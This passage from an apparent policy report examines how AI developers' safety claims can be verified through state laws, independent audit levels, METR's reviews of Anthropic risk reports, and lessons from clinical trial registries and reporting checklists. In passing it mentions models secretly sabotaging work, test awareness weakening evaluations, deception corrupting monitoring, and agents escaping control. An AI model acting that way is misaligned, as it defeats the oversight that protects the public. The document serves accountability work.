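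The state still has room to make such choices. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report with many co-writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions California faces in applying the law. The idea in its title is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. As written, SB 53 does far more to establish the trust than the verification. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services.)

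Gallagher would go further and have someone other than developers write the standards, much as an independent board writes the accounting rules for American companies. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 benefits from not being prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep test methods and danger thresholds out of the law, but it does less to justify letting a company omit the result of an assessment it designed itself.

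### New York, Illinois and possible amendments

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It describes compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

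New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also set a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. When developers report to several states, officials could check whether the same event appears in each set of reports. They would first need to agree on what counts as an incident, or they would face the same problem as with the 80 and the 27.

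OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before its models attacked Hugging Face, as *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes. In August 2026, the company said that California should amend the law to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Widening the definition of a reportable incident would be a useful start, because developers currently don't have to tell the state if they lose control of a model during testing and nobody is hurt.

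## Independent audits of AI developers' safety claims

California can fine a developer for a false safety statement, but someone first has to find out it is false. An independent auditor can do this without a lawsuit if the developer agrees or is legally required to open its records.

### From the published figure to the log

Halden reported that its model gave usable help with hacking in 38 of 2,000 trials, but readers couldn't tell whether Halden had done other runs. To check whether the claim is inflated, an auditor can ask for the test log, confirm that it shows 2,000 trials of the released version, and regrade some of the transcripts to see whether 38 is right. The auditor can then search the log for runs that are missing from the card.

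Auditors rarely have time to trace every figure. Suppose Halden's card contains 200 figures, ten of them wrong, and the auditor traces 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one error is about 66%, but it falls to 10% if only one figure is wrong. Random sampling can therefore expose widespread errors but will usually miss a single one, so auditors should also trace the figures on which the release decision depended.

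The auditor then signs an opinion, which readers can rely on without seeing the log. But an opinion that Halden's report is accurate doesn't show that Halden's model is safe. Even if all 2,000 trials happened as described, the model may still help attackers who word their requests in ways Halden never tried.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

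| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, a switch for its safety filters, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
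| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, records of decisions and computing use, past incidents, interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
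| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

If Halden ran its test five times and published the best result, a Level 1 auditor would probably miss it, because Level 1 auditors largely accept the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, they expected Level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible.

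They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate opinion on one model can still mislead readers about its developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models, which an audit limited to OpenAI's released products could have missed.

Readers often can't tell how thorough an outside test was. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards name the outside testers while others mention them only in general terms, often without describing their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers. Brundage and colleagues relied on published documents and their own experience, not a systematic count. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but anyone can check the system cards.

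### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed published reviews are by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and cover Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it made further edits in response to the reviews it received.

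METR published two reviews concerning Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examines whether the model might secretly work against people's interests. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines whether it could automate dangerous research.

| | Sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Start of review | 11 February | 6 March |
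| Draft review sent to Anthropic | 25 February | 14 April |
| Final versions sent to Anthropic | 4 March | 27 April |
| Access | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | A non-public supplement with the staff survey's questions, an internal review and some monitoring results |
| METR's verdict | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | Agreed that the risk was very low, but called the report's evidence inadequate |
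| Main dispute | Whether the model's awareness of being tested weakened the results | Whether a survey of 16 employees could rule out dangerous abilities |
| Effect on Anthropic's text | A revised draft resolved two significant and six minor issues | METR expected revisions to resolve one significant and one minor issue |

Access let METR judge things the public could not. METR read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public sabotage report and thought that publishing them would harm the company somewhat, while the public would learn little about the risk. It did think some information from one passage could safely have been published. Anthropic also told METR that a test of Opus 4.6's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments, even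 though the error had made the model look more dangerous than it was.

Anthropic's staff survey shows that an auditor can repeat a false statement as well as catch one. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, with improved tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its sabotage review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. During the later review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was fifteen "no" answers and one missing answer.

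METR had evidently accepted the company's summary in the first review. An auditor who accepts a summary can make an error in it more credible, which is a good reason to inspect the original answers.

Even the corrected result is weak evidence. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would still have recorded a unanimous "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

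Public use could supply this evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model, so the reviews came too late to inform that decision. METR also noted that its conclusions about automated research did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews but did not. METR did reword one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so readers would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's rights over future reviews to redacting sensitive information.

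### Wider access, then a gap

METR has also built its own case about risk instead of reviewing a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. According to METR, the companies could decide which of that evidence it published but had no editorial control, and none of the redacted information mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

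Outside review did not become routine. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review but did not.

Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse in the same report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. METR's spring reviews fell within that period but did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Testing the public version of the model would not have exposed the problem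 either. An auditor would have needed a list of every way people could access the model and records showing whether the filters ran on each.

In a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to have outsiders help develop new tests and to conduct independent risk assessments.

### Confidential reports in Europe

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the regulator sees much more than the public. Developers that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they bring one of the most capable models to the EU market. In it, they describe the model, explain why they consider its risks acceptable, and give their test results and methods. They also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which officials can use to check how the tests were graded. Developers need to publish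 only a summary, and only where it would help others assess or reduce the risks.

If Halden told the AI Office about a failure and left it out of its public summary, only officials could notice.

Developers that sign the code must also use independent outside evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues note that this duty applies only if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, allows the European Commission to begin enforcing the underlying legal duties with fines in August 2026. The full reports are confidential, so outsiders can't count the errors this system catches.

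### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only American AI law that requires audits. Members of Congress have drafted a bill that would have the federal government license auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

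The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor must describe any material breaches, assess the company's internal controls, explain the method used and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. These details come from the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature.

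The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, which include a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to consider whether the developer's safety claims are true, as well as whether it published the right documents. If OpenAI left risk tiers out of its reports in Illinois, the auditor would also have to judge whether OpenAI's framework required them.

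However, the bill does not specify how thoroughly the auditor must investigate. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. One auditor might interview staff and rerun tests while another mostly reads documents, and both could conclude that the developer had "substantially complied". State officials couldn't easily tell which kind of audit had been done, because the bill gives them only a redacted copy of the report.

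### Paying and finding auditors

An auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to be lenient. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep audit work separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. They also say that lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, that people should wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that payment should never depend on the findings.

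The Illinois bill bans payment by results and financial interests between auditor and developer, but it doesn't limit an auditor's dependence on one client or require a waiting period. It also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay auditors from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well such alternatives work and don't recommend a particular one.

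Changing who pays auditors would not remove every conflict of interest. An evaluator that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it takes no money from them. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that this pressure doesn't always keep evaluators quiet, but Anthropic had volunteered for the review. If access were compulsory, auditors would be freer to criticise a company that didn't want to be audited.

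Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. A lead auditor could widen the pool by hiring specialists for particular tasks and letting a developer's recent employees advise only on narrow technical questions, but would still need to know enough to challenge the specialists.

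A more basic objection is that the public must trust an opinion based on evidence it can't see. But an auditor knows which records it asked for, so it can report a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds records without a good reason. This restores part of the unravelling argument, because a developer can no longer hide a bad result by keeping the test secret, provided the auditor knows what to ask for.

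Auditors may struggle to get enough time. Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes get only days, but METR spent more than seven weeks on one section of one Anthropic report. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as governance once a year, outside the rush before a release, and check new models separately. They could also state which model version and safeguards an opinion covers, so that the opinion lapses when the developer changes either.

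## Clinical trial registries

An auditor can discover that a developer ran a test and hid the result only if the developer opens its logs. Medical researchers can expose hidden results without that access when clinical trials are registered before they begin.

### From plan to published paper

A trial measures many things about each patient, such as survival, hospital stays, blood pressure and side effects. Researchers name one or two of these in advance as primary outcomes, which determine the trial's main conclusion, and the rest are secondary outcomes. If researchers chose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they could pick whichever one favored the drug. When a useless drug is compared with a placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. Picking that outcome inflates the result, much as publishing only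 the best of several model variants does.

A registry restricts this choice in four steps:

1. **Plan.** Before enrolling the first patient, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) enters the outcomes in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and states when it will measure them.
2. **Edits.** The sponsor may change the entry later, but the registry dates every version and keeps the old ones.
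3. **Results.** For many trials of drugs and medical devices, American law requires the sponsor to submit results within a year of completion.
4. **Comparison.** Anyone can find the last version from before the first patient enrolled and check whether the published paper reports the same outcomes.

Outcome switching means replacing a trial's registered primary outcome with a different one in the paper. For example, a sponsor might register deaths within one year, then report hospital stays at six months as the main outcome. There may be a good reason for the switch, and CONSORT, a reporting checklist for trials, allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change in the paper.

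A 1997 American law called for a national registry, but few researchers outside cancer medicine used it at first, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009). In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that, from 2005, its members would consider a trial for publication only if the sponsor had registered it by the time enrolment began. A 2007 law required registration of many American trials within 21 days after the first patient joined. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) uses the painkiller rofecoxib to illustrate the danger of selective reporting. By 2000 there was evidence that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but the main trial paper left out findings on heart safety, and the drug stayed on the market until 2004.

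### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a full protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. They searched the published paper for every planned outcome. When they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a short letter for publication. CONSORT's organisers listed all five journals as endorsing its checklist for reporting trials.

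| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported as planned | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
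| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The count of 58 letters overstates the problem, because a few undeclared changes to secondary outcomes were enough to prompt a letter. By a stricter measure, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome entirely. But the papers also left out 367 of 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

These counts don't show how often researchers switched outcomes to get a better result. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that found eight earlier studies of this question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see outcomes that researchers had measured but left out.

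Each trial took one to seven hours to check, and senior researchers then repeated the work. The team put its coding sheets online so that anyone could challenge them, and feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies. The team also added two measures missing from its original plan and declared them in the paper, as CONSORT would require of a trial.

### How editors and authors replied

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the plan themselves. They can, but the comparison can take up to seven hours per paper, and few readers will spend that long. *JAMA* wrote that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes. Both journals said they lacked space to print every planned outcome, but the papers they published included several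 unplanned ones.

The editors of *Annals* agreed that planning outcomes in advance was important but added that "it is not an altar at which to worship", because an original plan can turn out to be wrong. CONSORT already allows for this, and Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. The editors' stronger point was that registry entries could be vague, incomplete or out of date. For one trial, Goldacre's team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A sponsor with several plans can cite whichever one matches its results. OpenAI's two safety frameworks create a similar difficulty.

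Editors also made mistakes when they disputed particular findings. Those at the *New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that one paper had reported patients' virus levels at week four. The paper gave the levels for the fourth week of treatment, but the plan called for a measurement four weeks after treatment ended.

A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), analysed replies from the trials' authors, who answered 20 of the 23 published letters. Some authors argued that they had fixed their outcomes before "data lock and unblinding", the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking favourable results, because nobody can pick them without that information. But readers can't verify that nobody looked early, and CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial began.

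Other authors objected to how the team counted outcomes. One group had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years, and the team counted 21 unplanned outcomes because it treated each measurement time as a separate outcome. This inflates the totals, though a researcher who can choose among many follow-up dates has more chances to find a good result. A third group wrote that its paper had promised to publish the missing cost results later. The team couldn't find that promise in the paper and asked where it was, but the journal didn't publish the question and the authors didn't reply.

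Goldacre and colleagues judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were assessing criticism of their own work, so that judgment warrants some caution. The facts are less open to dispute. The comparison found hundreds of undeclared changes, but journals rejected most of the letters about them, and only the *BMJ* issued a formal correction, to one trial.

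### What the edit history adds

A sponsor can also hide a switched outcome by editing the registry entry to match the paper. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used software to retrieve every saved version of the entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. Sponsors had changed the registered primary outcome after the trial started in 23% of the trials, and after the results were published in 8% of the trials.

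The researchers also read the papers from a random sample of 292 trials. In 120, the paper's primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41, the paper matched the latest entry, but that entry had changed since the trial began. Only two of these 161 papers disclosed the change. A reader who compared each paper with only the latest entry would have missed a quarter of the changes.

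Many of the changes were small, such as measuring an outcome after 48 hours instead of 24. Major changes, in which researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one, occurred in 23% of the sample. In 4%, a major change was visible only in the edit history. Matching papers with registry entries also requires judgment, and reviewers agreed only moderately, partly because 48 papers didn't clearly name a primary outcome.

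The number of edits to a registry entry is a poor measure of the sponsor's honesty. Companies changed the registered outcome in 47% of the trials they sponsored, compared with 14% for other sponsors. Holst and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies keep their entries more up to date.

Outcome switching remained common in trials of COVID-19 treatments. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that the registered and published primary outcomes differed in 104 of 212 trials. Only 16 of the 104 papers justified the change, though this was a higher rate than in Germany.

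### Does registration change the results?

If registration stops researchers from choosing outcomes after the fact, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

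Another of their findings suggests how registration could have caused the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the two successful trials were not among these, researchers could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 (56%) had they been free to choose the outcome afterwards, almost exactly the success rate of the earlier trials (57%).

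But a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration was the cause, because other changes around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. For example, the later trials were no less likely to compare the drug with a placebo, which is easier to beat than an established treatment. But they also noted that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so there may have been fewer effective drugs to test.

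The trials also changed in what they measured. According to the study's tables, ten of the 17 successful early trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery instead of deaths, strokes or heart attacks. A drug can succeed more easily on these indirect measures, and only about four of the 25 later trials used them. This explains some of the fall in the success rate but not most of it. Among trials that measured deaths or serious illness, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

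Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry was new or did not yet exist. Many of them probably registered after enrolling patients, so registration could not have fixed their outcomes at the start.

Rasmussen and colleagues avoided part of the timing problem by comparing registered and unregistered trials within one field. They collected 137 reports on 25 cancer drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2005. For 54 of them, the sponsor had registered the trial in an earlier calendar year than its first results. These reports were no less likely than the other 83 to favour the new drug. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a favourable result were 1.29 times as high for registered trials (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.08). The data are therefore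 consistent with registration nearly halving the odds of a favourable result, having no effect, or tripling them.

The choice of drugs may also have hidden an effect. Approved drugs have usually done well in trials, so the sample leaves out many of the failures that registration might have revealed. Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that registration does not appear to reduce bias unless sponsors must also report their results in full.

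There is thus good evidence that registries expose switched outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they prevent researchers from switching them.

### Late entries and missing results

A registry can expose a changed plan only if the sponsor registers in time. Trinquart and colleagues combined 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials and estimated that 53% had been registered at all. In the 24 studies that checked the date, only 20% of trials had been registered prospectively. A sponsor that registers late may already have seen some of the results, so its "plan" proves little. (Trinquart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not register a protocol for their own review.)

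Registration has become more common since then, especially among companies. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* examined trials that research ethics committees had approved. A quarter of the trials without industry sponsors were unregistered or registered late, compared with 7.8% of industry trials. Because the committees' records are independent of the registry, researchers can use them to find trials that were never registered.

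Many sponsors also fail to report results on time. In March 2026 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very likely fell under the reporting rules. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Sarah Wicks and David Clissold argue in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026) that most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or sponsors that no longer exist. The registry doesn't show why a result is missing, so it can't settle this disagreement.

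The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, until it corrects a violation, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. The agency first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to comply, then a formal notice, and may impose a fine if the sponsor doesn't act within 30 days. But by April 2026 it had sent only 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, Wicks and Clissold report. The March letters covered about 13 times as many trials as the total number of pre-notices sent in 13 years.

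In July 2026, the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed all eight formal notices and no penalties. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The lack of fines could partly mean that the warnings work, because a sponsor that reports its results after a pre-notice needs no further action. But it is also a matter of policy. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when a campaign group petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines, the agency agreed to the first request but refused the second, citing its discretion.

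Outsiders have taken over some of the monitoring. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University runs a public website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. Software can do most of this because the registry records each trial's completion date and the law sets a deadline. Missing results are therefore much easier to find than switched outcomes.

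### Registering AI tests

The same method would expose missing AI test results. Suppose Halden registers a plan in January to give its next model 200 hacking requests, ten times each, and to delay the release if the model helps in more than 5% of trials. If the June system card doesn't report the result, any reader can see that it is missing.

Developers could also borrow the idea of a primary outcome. The trials in COMPare had an average of 1.4 primary outcomes and 12.2 secondary ones. A developer whose system card contains hundreds of scores could likewise name in advance the few that its release decision will depend on. It could not decide afterwards that a failed test was unimportant.

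AI test plans change much faster than medical ones, sometimes weekly, as new attacks appear and testers fix faulty questions. A registry can handle this by dating every edit and keeping the old versions. Germany's experience suggests that developers would rarely explain changes unprompted, so the registry should require a reason for each. Someone other than the developer would also need to hold the record. If plans followed a fixed format, software could flag the kinds of changes that took the COMPare team hours to find, though people would still have to judge which ones mattered.

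The greatest difficulty is that a developer can run a test privately before registering it. A drug trial is hard to hide because it takes years and involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee. Halden could run its 2,000 trials in an afternoon, find that the model helped in 8%, reword the requests until the figure fell to 3%, and only then register the plan. Its public record would look perfect, and readers would trust the result more than if no registry existed.

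Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that running another version of an experiment on AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models' answers drift towards a number they have just seen, a human bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher could have published almost any conclusion by choosing which version to report. In Vaccaro's registration template, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Anyone hiding trial runs would therefore have to make a false statement, but outsiders would still need the logs to prove it false. In their scheme for documenting AI evaluations, Reuel and colleagues similarly ask whether a public, dated plan existed before anyone built the test.

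Another solution is to register a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tried this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), for research that uses language models to analyse data. They chose two tasks with known answers: estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and judging on which of two days a person had eaten less. They then looked for prompts and settings that produced a false finding on one model, and checked whether these produced the same finding on the next model released.

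The false finding did not reappear in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. The researchers then registered their own experiment and waited for a new model, and six of seven false findings disappeared on it. The evidence from the second task is weaker than it looks, because a result of 53% counted as a false finding when the true figure was 50%. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of days would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and would then fall short of it on the next attempt about 69% of the time, even without any manipulation.

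This approach is a weaker safeguard against developers than against outside researchers, because developers have early versions of the next model long before its release. Halden would have to register the test before training began, and even then it could train the model to pass. An outside body could reduce that risk by writing the exact requests and keeping them secret, while Halden registered only the subject of the test, the number of trials and the threshold.

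For tests that Halden writes itself, an auditor with access to the logs could compare the date of the first run with the date of registration. If the first run was on 3 February and the registration on 9 February, Halden had seen a result before it committed to the plan.

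## Reporting checklists and templates put to the test

Registering a test exposes a missing or altered result only if the developer describes the plan and the result in enough detail to compare them. One way to get that detail is to use a template, which is a form or checklist with an entry for each required fact. STREAM is one such checklist for AI. Medical researchers have had similar checklists since the 1990s and have run randomised trials to test whether they improve reports.

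A report can improve by becoming more complete or more accurate. Suppose a template asks Halden how many trials it ran, and the true number is 2,000. Leaving the entry blank would make the report incomplete, while writing "5,000" would make it complete but inaccurate. Someone who has only the report can count the blanks but can't tell a true number from a false one. Researchers who study checklists usually have only the report too, so nearly all trials of checklists have measured completeness.

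### Asking authors for a completed form

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, the journal asked authors to fill in a checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of reporting guidelines for animal research, and to give the page where they had reported each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors, who didn't know which authors had received the request, then checked the 672 accepted papers against the 38 items in the guidelines.

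No paper in either group reported every relevant item. The median paper covered 39.5% of them if the journal had asked for a checklist and 36.8% if it hadn't. The only item that improved significantly was the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which 74% of papers described when asked for a checklist and 52% described otherwise. About 19% of papers in both groups said whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had been treated, which matters much more for judging a result than living conditions do.

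Authors returned the form for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, so refusal doesn't explain the failure. But nobody at the journal compared the forms with the manuscripts. The main effect of the request was to add about three days to a typical manuscript's time in the editorial office.

*GoodReports* (2021), a small pilot study, compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a reporting checklist at submission. Five authors added something to their methods sections, and the other 15 added nothing. By that stage the paper is already written, and authors can treat the checklist as paperwork.

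Journals' written instructions do no better on their own. After an unflattering audit in 2016, the publisher of the *Journal of Neurophysiology* told authors to follow several new reporting practices. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist* (2023) audited 580 papers the journal published in 2019 and 2020, and found that several practices had stayed the same or worsened. Among papers with results that narrowly missed statistical significance, 64% contained misinterpretations that inflated those results.

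### Five other ways to use a checklist

Other researchers gave authors more help, gave it earlier, or gave it to someone else:

- **A customised list.** CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials, has extra versions for particular designs. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting of randomised trials*, built a website that combined the right versions for each author. Authors at 46 journals used it while revising their papers.
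- **Reminders to reviewers.** Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check each one. They ran one trial on papers with results and another on published plans for trials.
- **A template for the whole article.** Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, sent authors a Word document with the required items already under each heading. Authors received it when they were starting to write.
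- **Requests from a specialist.** Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had a researcher who knew CONSORT well check eight items in each manuscript and write to the authors about what was missing.
- **Prompts during writing.** Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, gave each of 41 students the plan of a real trial and four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three of the parts, chosen at random, the screen showed the facts to include above the box where the student was writing.

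| Trial | Papers assessed | Required items reported with the help | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues, form at submission | 672 | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Hopewell and colleagues, customised list | 197 | 51% | 47% |
| Speich and colleagues, reminders (results) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, reminders (plans) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Struthers and colleagues, article template | 37 | 57% | 50% |
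| Blanco and colleagues (2020), specialist | 24 | 7.0 of 8 | 5.7 of 8 |
| Barnes and colleagues, prompts | 41 | Score of 7.1 out of 10 | Score of 5.0 out of 10 |

The trials used different lists, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The overall difference was statistically significant only in the last two rows.

Some of the trials that found no benefit are more informative than others. Hopewell and colleagues hoped for a gain of 15 percentage points, and their margin of error rules out a gain of more than 10. Struthers and colleagues recruited 130 authors but received only 37 finished manuscripts, so their result is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 18.

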